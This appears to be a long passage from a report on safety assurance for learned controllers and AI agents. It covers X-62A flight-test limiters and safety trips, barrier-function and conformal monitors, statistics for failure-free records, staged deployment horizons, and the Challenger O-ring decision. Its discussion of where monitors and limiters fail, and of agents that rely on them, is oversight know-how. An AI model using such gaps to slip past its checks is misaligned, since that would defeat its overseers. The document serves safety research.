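The best-known test of learned controllers under a limiter used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School had modified to imitate other aircraft. The Air Current reports that the X-62A's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and did not change it when they upgraded the aircraft for AI in 2022. According to Calspan (2022), a company that maintains the aircraft, the test software runs alongside the original flight computer. The safety pilot can also disengage the software by hand.

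The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, first let machine-learning agents control the X-62A in December 2022. By September 2023 they had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the Test Pilot School, told Defense One that the team had uploaded changes while the jet was waiting to take off and had switched between versions of an agent in the air (*An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024). A team relying only on evidence about the controller could hardly have justified changing it so quickly. The X-62A also let the programme skip a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA (2023).

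The team still built up to close engagements gradually. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents learned to dogfight in billions of simulations, which at first had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The developers added those rules before the live flights. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16, first in defensive manoeuvres, then in offensive ones, and then in nose-to-nose engagements in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, a collision course would have left them just over a second before impact.

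Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, lists criteria for calling off an engagement, including descending below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Before flying, the company's agents were expected to win more than 90 per cent of offensive matches and lose fewer than 10 per cent of defensive ones. Even so, pilots found early versions too aggressive when closing in to shoot, and engineers retrained them to adjust their approach speed according to range.

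Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that each test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally, even though the pilots were "completely unproven robots". That was probably fair for the hazards the safety trips covered. It is less reassuring about collisions, since Valpiani called dogfighting inherently dangerous for humans too and cited dozens of midair collisions in fighter training and operations.

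Kohler also reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but he does not report how often the automatic trips acted. That number would be more informative about the agents, because each trip means an agent was about to cross a limit.

### Later flights with learned pilots

In autumn 2025, test pilot students flew at least five new agents on the X-62A in about half a dozen flights. The agents had to dodge simulated missiles, and the crew took over if one exceeded the safety parameters. Aerospace America describes an agent that, to turn left, banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Limits on speed, height and load would not necessarily rule out such a manoeuvre.

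Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept a real T-38 jet, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Real sensor data are noisier and harder to predict, so the conditions were new even for an aircraft that had already flown learned agents. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes parallel tests in which the team tried an agent from an outside supplier and improved safety rules meant to stop an agent from breaking limits set by its operators.

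### Control barrier functions

A safety trip takes control away all at once, which ends the test. A gentler limiter changes only the dangerous part of a command. Many of these use a control barrier function, a number h that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The limiter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is how fast the margin is changing, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh.) Suppose h is an aircraft's height above a minimum altitude, and α is 0.1 per second. At 1,000 feet above the minimum, the aircraft can descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 100 feet above, it can descend at only 10 feet per second, and at the minimum it can't descend at all. The limiter leaves the pilot's command unchanged if it meets the condition,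 and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does.

The aircraft may be unable to carry out the limiter's substitute command. A jet diving at 900 feet per second cannot level off instantly, even if the formula requires it. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, ran such a limiter in simulation and acknowledged that simply capping its commands at what the aircraft can do would void the guarantee.

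Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, get round this by checking the fallback directly. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn immediately. The margin, h, is the smallest margin at any point in that simulated escape, including whether the aircraft completes it. Guardrails then blends the two commands:

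command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the fallback gains influence. If the engineers choose β so that the two commands count equally at a margin of 500 feet, the fallback's share is 25 per cent at 1,000 feet, 93 per cent at 50 feet and 100 per cent at zero.

### The Guardrails flights

The researchers tested Guardrails on the X-62A in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed all 14 test points. A human pilot supplied the commands and tried to break the limits, as instructed.

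In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both limits. It stayed inside, although it bounced gently up and down near the limits as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. In another, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards forbidden airspace, and Guardrails kept the jet flying parallel to the boundary. The last test combined a boundary, a minimum altitude and a limit on g-forces, and the pilot repeatedly tried to break them for ten minutes.

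The aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had capped the command at 4 g, but the real control system overshot because it was more complicated than the one in the model. The model treated the aircraft as a point, ignored wind and assumed the angle of attack was zero. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the cap or using a better model.

These flights are good evidence that the limiter can handle a determined human, but they did not test it with a learned pilot. The proof covers almost any controller, learned or not, whose commands do not jump abruptly as the aircraft's state changes, but it applies only to the simplified model. A neural network could send rapid or unusual sequences of commands that a human would not, and these might excite behaviour that the model leaves out. The flights also do not show whether a learned pilot would fly well inside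 the limits.

### Deciding when to abort

Guardrails needs a good model of how the aircraft will respond, but engineers often fly tests because they don't have one. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) propose using simulations of many possible aircraft to set the abort criterion.

In their example, a pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A run is unsafe if sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The researchers draw the aircraft's characteristics at random from a known range, simulate the manoeuvre, and repeat until they have 50 unsafe runs. From each, they save the readings from a quarter of a second before the limit was reached.

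During a flight, a linear model uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. The monitor then calculates a score:

score = (distance to the nearest unsafe case)² − (distance to the nearest safe case)²

A lower score means that the prediction looks more like the unsafe runs. To choose the threshold, the researchers rank the scores of the 50 unsafe runs from lowest to highest. If they are willing to miss 10 per cent of unsafe runs, the monitor alerts the pilot whenever the score is at or below the 46th score in that ranking. A new unsafe run is equally likely to land in any of the 51 positions among the old ones, and the monitor would miss it only if it landed in the top five, so the chance of a miss is 5/51, or 9.8 per cent.

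By the same reasoning, a stricter guarantee needs more unsafe runs. With 50, the lowest miss rate that can usefully be guaranteed is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. To guarantee a miss rate of at most one in 1,000, the researchers would need 999 unsafe runs, which is feasible only because the crashes are simulated. A lower miss rate also means more false alarms.

In simulated tests, the miss rate stayed within the bound. The method did not outperform a simpler rule that compared the predicted acceleration with the known limit, but Feldman and colleagues argue that their method would also work when a safety requirement, such as one based on a structural analysis, is too complicated to check in flight.

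The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft resembles a random draw from the simulated ones. On the G650, the ground's effect on the stall angle was more than twice Gulfstream's estimate. If engineers had simulated only values close to that estimate, the real aircraft would have been outside the range and the guarantee would not have applied. A quarter of a second is also very little warning for a person. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying that the best pilot needs "a few tenths of a second" to act. The alert might be more useful for triggering an automatic fallback.

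### Hazards a limiter misses

A limiter can protect only against hazards that it measures. In some of the Guardrails flights, the X-62A lost speed rapidly, which can lead to a stall. Guardrails did not control airspeed and had no limit on angle of attack, so Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on angle of attack and pitch. A limiter can also fail together with the controller if both rely on the same faulty sensor.

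A limiter also works only if there is time to recover from the hazard. Limiters are therefore better at keeping an aircraft from flying too low, where a pilot or a computer can pull up, than at preventing a collision at close range. Similarly, limits on a software agent's permissions help only if they block a harmful action before it takes effect, or if someone can undo the action afterward.

Hobbs and colleagues say that a limiter should not replace having some confidence in the main controller. A poor controller will keep pushing the system towards its limits, where any error in the limiter's model matters most. But because nobody can yet prove much about large neural networks, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes limiters as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. On that basis, an authority could certify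 the controller, limiter and fallback together.

Suppose an agent flies for 100 hours without an accident, but the limiter acts 20 times. Some of those events might have been crashes without the limiter, so the record does not support removing it. If the limiter never acts, the record is better evidence about the agent, but it contains no evidence that the limiter works. Testers therefore need to record every intervention and provoke some deliberately, as the Guardrails pilot did. An agent that trains with a limiter may also learn to rely on it, which would make its record weaker evidence of how it flies alone.

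The tests also cover the fallback. On the X-62A, it was a human in the cockpit. DARPA (2026) reports that pilots were still on board when the Air Force began flying AI agents on modified standard F-16s in the summer of 2026. The Air Force wants to use this work to develop drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. A drone has no safety pilot to take over when a limiter trips, so engineers will have to build another fallback and verify it separately.

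## How much failure-free operation justifies the next step

Suppose the airline's agent has handled ten disputed refunds without a mistake while staff checked its work, and the airline now wants it to handle them alone. A limiter can cap what the agent pays out, but someone still has to decide whether ten cases are enough. Ten is very few, and the number needed depends on the size of the next step and on what the airline had reason to believe about the agent beforehand.

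### What a clean record rules out

If the agent fails on each case independently with probability p, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate that a clean run cannot rule out at a stated confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, it is the rate at which a clean run would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

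After ten cases without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 25.9 per cent. An agent that mishandles a quarter of all disputed refunds would still have a better than 5 per cent chance of handling all ten correctly. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 failure-free cases. For long runs of n cases, the bound is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many cases.

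*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human injury rate.

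The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. A car as safe as a human driver would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death, and a car twice as safe would have about a 22 per cent chance. Most cars that are safe enough would therefore fail the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

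Here, "95 per cent confidence" means a car that was not safe enough would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing this record. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the car is safe enough. Zhao and colleagues stress the difference, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the car before the test.

### Checking the results as they come in

If one failure ends the trial, the airline's staff can check the results as often as they like without making a bad agent more likely to pass, because it must still get through all 300 cases without a failure.

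The difficulty starts when the airline tolerates some failures. To show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, it needs 299 cases with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. Suppose it approves the agent as soon as the agent meets any of these standards. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of meeting each standard taken alone, but about a 9 per cent chance of being approved, because if it misses the first standard it can still meet the second or third. If the airline kept extending the trial and applying new standards, such an agent would eventually pass.

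A raw success rate can mislead even when the results are checked only once. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) compares approving a controller because it landed often enough in tests with approving it only when there is high confidence that its true success rate meets the requirement. The first approach was too optimistic for controllers near the required standard. For example, if the requirement is 90 per cent, a controller that only just meets it has a 39 per cent chance of landing successfully at least 19 times out of 20, but a less than 1 per cent chance of doing so at least 190 times out of 200. Both thresholds are a 95 per cent success rate.

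A sequential test remains valid no matter how often the airline checks the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on a gambler's bets. In the simplest version, the gambler starts with $1 and, on every case, bets that the agent's failure rate is below some limit, u. Each success multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λu, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u), where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bets. If the true failure rate is u or higher, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The airline can therefore check after every case and stop as soon as the total reaches $20.

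With u = 1 per cent and the largest bets, λ = 1, this takes 302 clean cases, only three more than the fixed test, but one failure would wipe out 99 per cent of the money. With λ = 0.5 it takes 601 clean cases. A failure then costs about half the money, and the gambler needs about 137 more clean cases to win it back. Li and colleagues average over all values of λ, so nobody has to guess in advance how many failures there will be.

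Li and colleagues' own method bounds the chance that the next task will produce a new kind of failure, meaning one that the existing fixes would not deal with. This probably suits AI agents better, because few agents get through hundreds of realistic tasks without any failure, and developers can often fix or plan for the failures they have seen. Testing stops when the bound falls below a chosen level. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their bounds were tighter than those from a simpler method that corrects for repeated looks at the data. The bound leaves out repeats of old kinds of failure, so it is useful only if the fixes work. It also doesn't cover how much harm a new kind of failure would do.

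### Confidence for the next stretch only

The zero-failure bound gives little support for an expansion step. Suppose the agent has handled 299 cases without a failure and the airline wants it to handle 299 more. If the true failure rate is at the bound, the agent has only a 5 per cent chance of handling those without a failure too.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes that developers work out how much further the system can run with an acceptable chance of a mishap, run it that far, and use the new record to justify going further. The claim at each step is more modest than saying the system is safe enough for its whole life, and evidence can support it.

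The method needs three quantities:

- P is the *prior confidence*, the probability before operation begins that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap.
- T is the amount of past operation without a mishap, measured in something like trips, miles or vehicle-months.
- kT is the *confidence horizon*, the amount of future operation for which the team can expect no mishap with the confidence it requires.

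The calculation is an example of *conservative Bayesian inference*. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as results arrive. Such a detailed starting point is very hard to justify for a new system. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, in this case P, and the prediction is the worst one consistent with it. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that in the worst case the system has probability P of never failing and probability 1 − P of failing at a single rate, q.

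Let y be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past period, so y = (1 − q)^T. There are two ways to get a clean record. The system may be fault-free, which has probability P, or it may be faulty and lucky, which has probability (1 − P)y. A mishap follows only if the system is faulty, gets through the past period, and then fails during the next kT, which has probability (1 − P)y(1 − y^k). Given the clean record, the chance of a mishap is therefore

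(1 − P) × y(1 − y^k) / (P + (1 − P)y)

Nobody knows y, so the assessor uses the value between 0 and 1 that makes the result largest. This worst case lies between a very unreliable system, which would almost certainly have failed already, and a very reliable one, which would probably get through the next stretch too.

For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the maximum is at y ≈ 0.69:

0.1 × 0.69 × (1 − 0.69⁵) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 0.06

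A team that was 90 per cent sure the system had no dangerous faults, and has since run it without a mishap, can be at least 94 per cent confident that it will run for five times as long again without one. If the next period is only as long as the past one, the figure rises to about 97 per cent.

Bishop and colleagues calculated how much prior confidence a team needs for various horizons. The table shows some of their results.

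| Length of next stretch | P needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × past operation | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 × past operation | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 × past operation | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 × past operation | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A failure-free record adds almost nothing to the case for a step 100 times as long as the record, because the team needs about as much confidence before counting the record as it wants after. For short steps, the record can supply much of the confidence needed. This is a good argument for expanding gradually, and it doesn't require a measure of distance between conditions. However, it applies only to more operation under the same conditions.

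The idea came from aviation. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, noted that regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the whole life of an aircraft type, although flight tests might provide only about 1,000 flights. The Airbus A320 family had by then made over 62 million flights. They suggested that certification works because, in effect, it needs to justify only the first six months with a small fleet, which then provide evidence for the next six months with a larger one. They proposed to test this explanation by asking certifiers whether they found it plausible and what values of P they would assign.

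### Growing a fleet

Bishop and colleagues illustrate the method with a fleet of test cars, each driving 10,000 kilometres a month. A decision maker is 80 per cent confident (P = 0.8) that the cars cause no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90 per cent confidence that there will be no accident during the tests. A car with exactly that accident rate would have about a 1 per cent chance of an accident in its first million kilometres, so the decision maker can treat it as fault-free over that distance. With these confidence levels, k is about 3.

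One car runs for a month without an accident, which provides one vehicle-month of evidence and a horizon of three vehicle-months. The developer can therefore run three cars for the next month. If they also have no accidents, the total is four vehicle-months and the horizon is 12, which is more than enough to run nine cars for a month. If that month is also free of accidents, the total is 13 vehicle-months and the horizon is 39. A fleet that stays at nine cars can then run for another 39/9, or about 4.3, months.

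If the 80 per cent prior confidence is justified, the chance that the cars are faulty is at most 20 per cent however many steps there are, so accepting a 10 per cent risk at every step does not make an accident almost inevitable. The first month is a more serious problem. Before the car has driven anywhere, the decision maker has only the 80 per cent prior confidence, which is less than the 90 per cent required, so the formula cannot justify the seed region. The developer needs stronger evidence for that region, or a way to limit the harm, such as a safety driver.

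The horizon is an amount of operation, so a larger fleet uses it up faster. Suppose a factory adds cars at a constant rate. The number of cars on the road grows in proportion to time, t, so their total operation grows in proportion to t². If h is the calendar time until the fleet reaches its horizon, total operation by then will be k + 1 times what it is now:

(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

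For k = 5, a fleet of constant size that has run for one year without a mishap has a horizon of five more years. If the fleet has instead been growing at a constant production rate, the horizon is only about 1.45 years, whatever that rate is.

A sudden increase in fleet size shortens the horizon further. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years in a restricted setting such as a mine, and then ten more start work every month. The horizon drops to about 10 months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year before adding ten a month, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months, which leaves more time to notice a problem.

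A software deployment can grow much faster than a fleet of vehicles. If the airline has run 20 copies of its agent for a month and k is 3, its horizon is 60 copy-months. Running 2,000 copies would use that up in less than a day. A cap on the number of copies is therefore a safety limit, even when every copy does the same work.

### Carrying evidence into new conditions and new versions

When the system or its conditions change, the strictest response is to restart the count of failure-free operation from zero. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, though less so.

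Their alternative is to estimate the probability, φ, that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues had used this approach for a car that moves from City A to City B. The developer wants 95 per cent confidence that the car's death rate in City B is no higher than the human one. It starts out 90 per cent confident that the rate in City A is at least 100 times lower than that. With that much prior confidence, 69 million miles without a death are enough for City A, compared with 275 million under the zero-failure bound. (With only 10 per cent prior confidence, it would take 476 million.)

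Suppose the car has driven those 69 million miles in City A. If the developer is certain that City B is no worse, the car needs no further miles there. If the developer is 99 per cent sure, the car needs about 19 million miles in City B, and if the developer is only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than City A required.

That last result arises because the developer's 90 per cent prior confidence was about City A, and the only thing linking it to City B is the belief that B is no worse. If the developer could defend the same prior confidence for City B directly, it would do better to assess B from scratch. An extremely long clean record in A can even weaken the case for B, because the better the car looks in A, the more seriously a cautious assessor has to take the possibility that A is unusually easy and that B is worse.

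More recently, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a car that had driven in a city in autumn and winter and would now drive there in spring and summer. They found that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions could replace about 120 in the new ones. They assumed 80 per cent prior confidence, for each season, that the chance of failure per scenario was at most 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent confidence that summer was no worse than winter. They wanted to support a weaker claim, that the failure rate was at most 1 in 1,000.

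The benefit of adding old evidence was also levelling off. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raised confidence from 84.4 to 89.9 per cent. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving cannot resolve doubt about whether summer is worse. The figures come from a worked example, not a real car, so the exchange rate of about eight to one is not a general rule.

This transfer is hard to use for envelope expansion, mainly because it goes from harder conditions to easier ones. In the example, 14 per cent of scenarios were adverse in the first season and 9 per cent in the second. Developers who expand an envelope usually move from easy conditions to hard ones, and nobody could be 90 per cent confident that snow is no worse than dry roads. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the worst-case confidence in the new conditions is zero if φ is no greater than the prior doubt about the old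 ones.

Testers can sometimes establish a bound that also holds in harder conditions by making the tests harder than ordinary use. Salako and colleagues describe a test with the same kinds of task as real operation, but more of the kinds on which the system fails most often. For example, the airline could run a trial in which half of the requests are disputed refunds. At the failure rates used earlier, 1 in 100 for disputed refunds and 1 in 10,000 for simple rebookings, the agent would fail about 51 times per 10,000 requests in the trial, compared with about twice in ordinary use and 21 times during the storm. A bound established in the trial would therefore cover the storm as well, unless the airline was wrong about which requests are hard.

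The calculation for a new version of the software is the same, with versions in place of cities. Salako and colleagues give examples of evidence that could support φ, such as the removal of known defects or the addition of an independent safety monitor, but none of it is conclusive because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. φ is even harder to support for a retrained model. Zhao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from a falling rate of interventions by safety drivers, because a downward trend over many updates does not guarantee that the latest one was an improvement. If an update made the system worse, a forecast made right after it would not show the change until the next failure.

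*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a safety argument developers might make for a new version of a language model. Earlier versions have run safely for over a year, and the new version does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks, so the developers infer that it is safe too. This is an unquantified claim about φ. Its strength depends on how well the benchmarks represent actual use, and they may miss the behaviour that retraining has changed.

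*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to agents that modify themselves, treating each version as a new candidate. A version that passes its offline tests first runs with limited traffic, tools and permissions. If it fails there, the old version returns, but the paper notes that this does not undo what the new version has already done in the outside world.

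### Where the prior confidence comes from

The confidence horizon depends heavily on P, so a team that overestimates P will expand too fast. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to estimate it. An organisation may have built a series of similar products that turned out to have no dangerous faults, or it may know what share of faults its checks catch and use that to estimate the chance that none remain. They admit that both methods are uncertain, since no one can be sure that a past product was fault-free, only that it ran for a long time without trouble. They also concede that few organisations have collected the necessary data.

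Past experience is a reason for caution, even with expensive systems that their developers have checked extensively. Bishop and colleagues mention two such systems. The first Ariane 5 rocket had control software that was certain to destroy it, and early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight.

The probability P that a large neural network has no dangerous faults is probably close to zero. Bishop and colleagues think a high P is more plausible for a simple safety monitor, particularly in a restricted place such as a factory or a mine. This supports using the limiters described earlier, but retraining the main controller can change a monitor's success rate even if the monitor stays the same, because that rate depends on which dangerous situations the controller gets into. For the airline's agent, P might be high for preventing refunds above the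 tool's $200 limit but low for preventing refunds to the wrong customer.

A team that cannot claim a zero failure rate can claim a very low one, as in the test-car example. But the conservative method then never predicts a rate lower than the one claimed. If the team begins with confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the method still predicts a rate no better than 1 in 1,000 after a billion clean cases. Bishop and colleagues recognise that nobody would find this credible, and say developers would need to keep gathering other evidence, such as simulations, to justify a lower rate.

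Starting assumptions that sound pessimistic do not reliably avoid these problems, and Strigini and Povyakalo show that they can leave an assessor far too optimistic. Suppose an assessor gives the system a 50 per cent chance of being fault-free and, if it is faulty, treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. This seems very cautious, because a faulty system would then fail half the time on average. But a system that bad would fail almost immediately, so a few clean trials nearly rule it out. After 100 clean trials, this assessor would put the chance of a failure in the next 100 at about 0.5 per cent. With the same 50 per cent chance of being fault-free but the least favourable assumption about failure rates, the figure would be about 17 per cent.

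### What one mishap does

If a fault causes even one mishap, the system was not fault-free, so P drops to zero and the argument no longer supports any horizon. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength of the method. When a supposedly fault-free product fails, engineers normally take it out of service until they have found the cause, and the repaired product needs a new assessment.

This is sensible for a factory crane that should never have an accident, but it doesn't work for a large fleet of cars on public roads, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have accidents. If the acceptable rate is one in 100 million trips, a fleet that just meets it has about a 10 per cent chance of an accident in its first 10 million trips. An early accident might be bad luck, or the cars might be ten times as dangerous as they should be. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method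 cannot be used to tell which. It is meant for the early period, before an acceptably safe fleet would be expected to have any accidents.

Other versions of conservative inference allow for failures, but they require much more operation when failures occur. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim that a car causes at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, again starting with 90 per cent confidence that it is far safer. Their formula requires about 186 million miles with no deaths and 3.88 billion with one.

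The details of the failure matter too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. Suppose the monitor raises one false alarm, and the assessor has no evidence about how often good monitors make each kind of error. For all the assessor knows, good monitors occasionally miss a danger but never raise a false alarm. In that worst case, the false alarm proves that this monitor is not good, and no amount of failure-free operation afterwards can restore confidence in it.

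If the log recorded only "one failure", without its type, the same assessor could regain confidence after a finite number of clean cases. The assessor would then reach a more favourable conclusion from less information, which Salako and Muhammad rightly treat as a warning about coarse records. When the type is recorded, the number of cases needed is still finite if there is evidence that even good monitors make some errors of each type. The practical lesson is to record what kind of failure occurred and to find out before deployment which kinds to expect.

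### Records that do not represent the future

All these calculations assume that future cases will come from the same mix as past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter safety, and add that a single test car cannot sample every region where a fleet will drive. The evidence used to justify the first expansion steps is therefore the least likely to be representative.

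The size of the error depends on what P means. Suppose P is the probability that the system has no dangerous faults, with P at 0.9 and k at 5. If a change in usage makes a faulty system fail ten times as often, each future case counts as roughly ten past ones. The effective value of k is then 50, and the worst-case chance of a mishap rises from 6 to about 9 per cent. It cannot exceed 10 per cent, because a system with no dangerous faults is safe under any mix of cases. But if P is only the team's confidence that the failure rate is very low in the old mix, the 10 per cent limit no longer holds, because the rate may not be low in the new one.

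Cases can also be related. A car that misjudges one patch of fog is more likely to misjudge the next, and 1,000 miles on the same quiet road are weaker evidence than 1,000 miles on different roads. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative inference to assessors who doubt that cases are independent. They find that if prior confidence is too low, a long run without failures eventually reduces confidence in the system, because it starts to look like a lucky streak. In some circumstances, a record with a few failures would give more confidence than a perfect one. They conclude that assessors should check before testing whether their prior confidence is high enough, since otherwise even good results will not help.

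### Deploying under acknowledged uncertainty

Developers of driverless cars will probably never have conclusive evidence of safety before they deploy. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), the safety engineers Koopman and Wagner argue that only large-scale operation can resolve the uncertainty, but a standard that requires high confidence beforehand forbids that operation. They propose letting a developer deploy if the best estimate is that the car will be safe enough, even if the range of uncertainty includes unacceptable outcomes.

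They attach four conditions. The developer must do as much analysis, simulation and testing as practicable, follow established engineering standards, monitor the cars closely and fix problems after deployment, and have a strong safety culture. Monitoring has to include near misses, because waiting for a pattern of deaths would be too late. If near misses are much more common than crashes, investigating them can reduce uncertainty faster than crashes accumulate.

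Koopman and Wagner show why testing alone can miss rare hazards. They imagine a developer that has driven 10 million miles of road tests and run 10 billion miles of simulation based on 100 million miles of recorded driving. A hazard that arises about once every 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the recordings, in which case the simulator will probably leave it out too. If there are ten such hazards, three or four will typically be missing, and cars will meet one of the missing hazards roughly every 27 million miles. If every such encounter were fatal, the cars would be over three times as deadly as human drivers, even with a perfect test record.

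This differs from a better-known argument for early deployment. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that introducing cars 10 per cent safer than human drivers and improving them over time would save 1.1 million lives by 2070. That argument assumes people know the cars are safer, whereas Koopman and Wagner address the harder situation in which the cars might turn out to be more dangerous.

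The proposal does not allow a developer to release a poor product and promise to fix it later, or to use the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse for ignoring well-established practices elsewhere in the car. But an outsider will find it hard to judge whether a company has a strong safety culture, and the people exposed to the risk include pedestrians who never agreed to it. Gulfstream had two near misses before the G650 crash and enough data to understand them, so collecting feedback is not enough if nobody has to act on it before the next step.

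Koopman and Wagner also don't say how much uncertainty is too much. In the early stages, the confidence horizon could help by capping how many cars a developer may add before reviewing the evidence from the existing ones. The cap would be only as good as the prior confidence behind it, so a regulator would have reason to examine the basis for P before approving the fleet size.

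## Accidents caused by leaving the verified region

A clean safety record is a reason to keep operating the same system in the same conditions. In four aerospace accidents, teams kept relying on earlier evidence after a change in the conditions, the system or what the system was allowed to do. Official investigators later identified what had changed and, in most cases, which test would have exposed the danger.

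### Challenger: a launch in colder weather

The Space Shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, each assembled from segments with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. At ignition, pressure inside the booster widened the gap at each joint in about half a second. The O-ring had to spring back fast enough to keep the joint sealed, but rubber springs back slowly when it is cold. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in Challenger's right booster and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

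The space shuttle Challenger launched at an air temperature of 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. The report estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint was at 28°F, give or take 5 degrees. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the joints had been at 53°F, and hot gas had damaged three O-rings.

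The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, discussed a forecast of 31°F with NASA for three hours. Cherry's *Challenger* explains what went wrong with the data, drawing on a 1989 reanalysis by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. The engineers and NASA looked at a chart of the seven flights on which these joints had O-ring damage. Three O-rings were damaged on the flight at 53°F, two on the flight at 75°F, and one on each of the flights at 57, 58, 63, 70 and 70°F. The points formed a rough U, so the group concluded that the flight history showed no evidence of a temperature effect.

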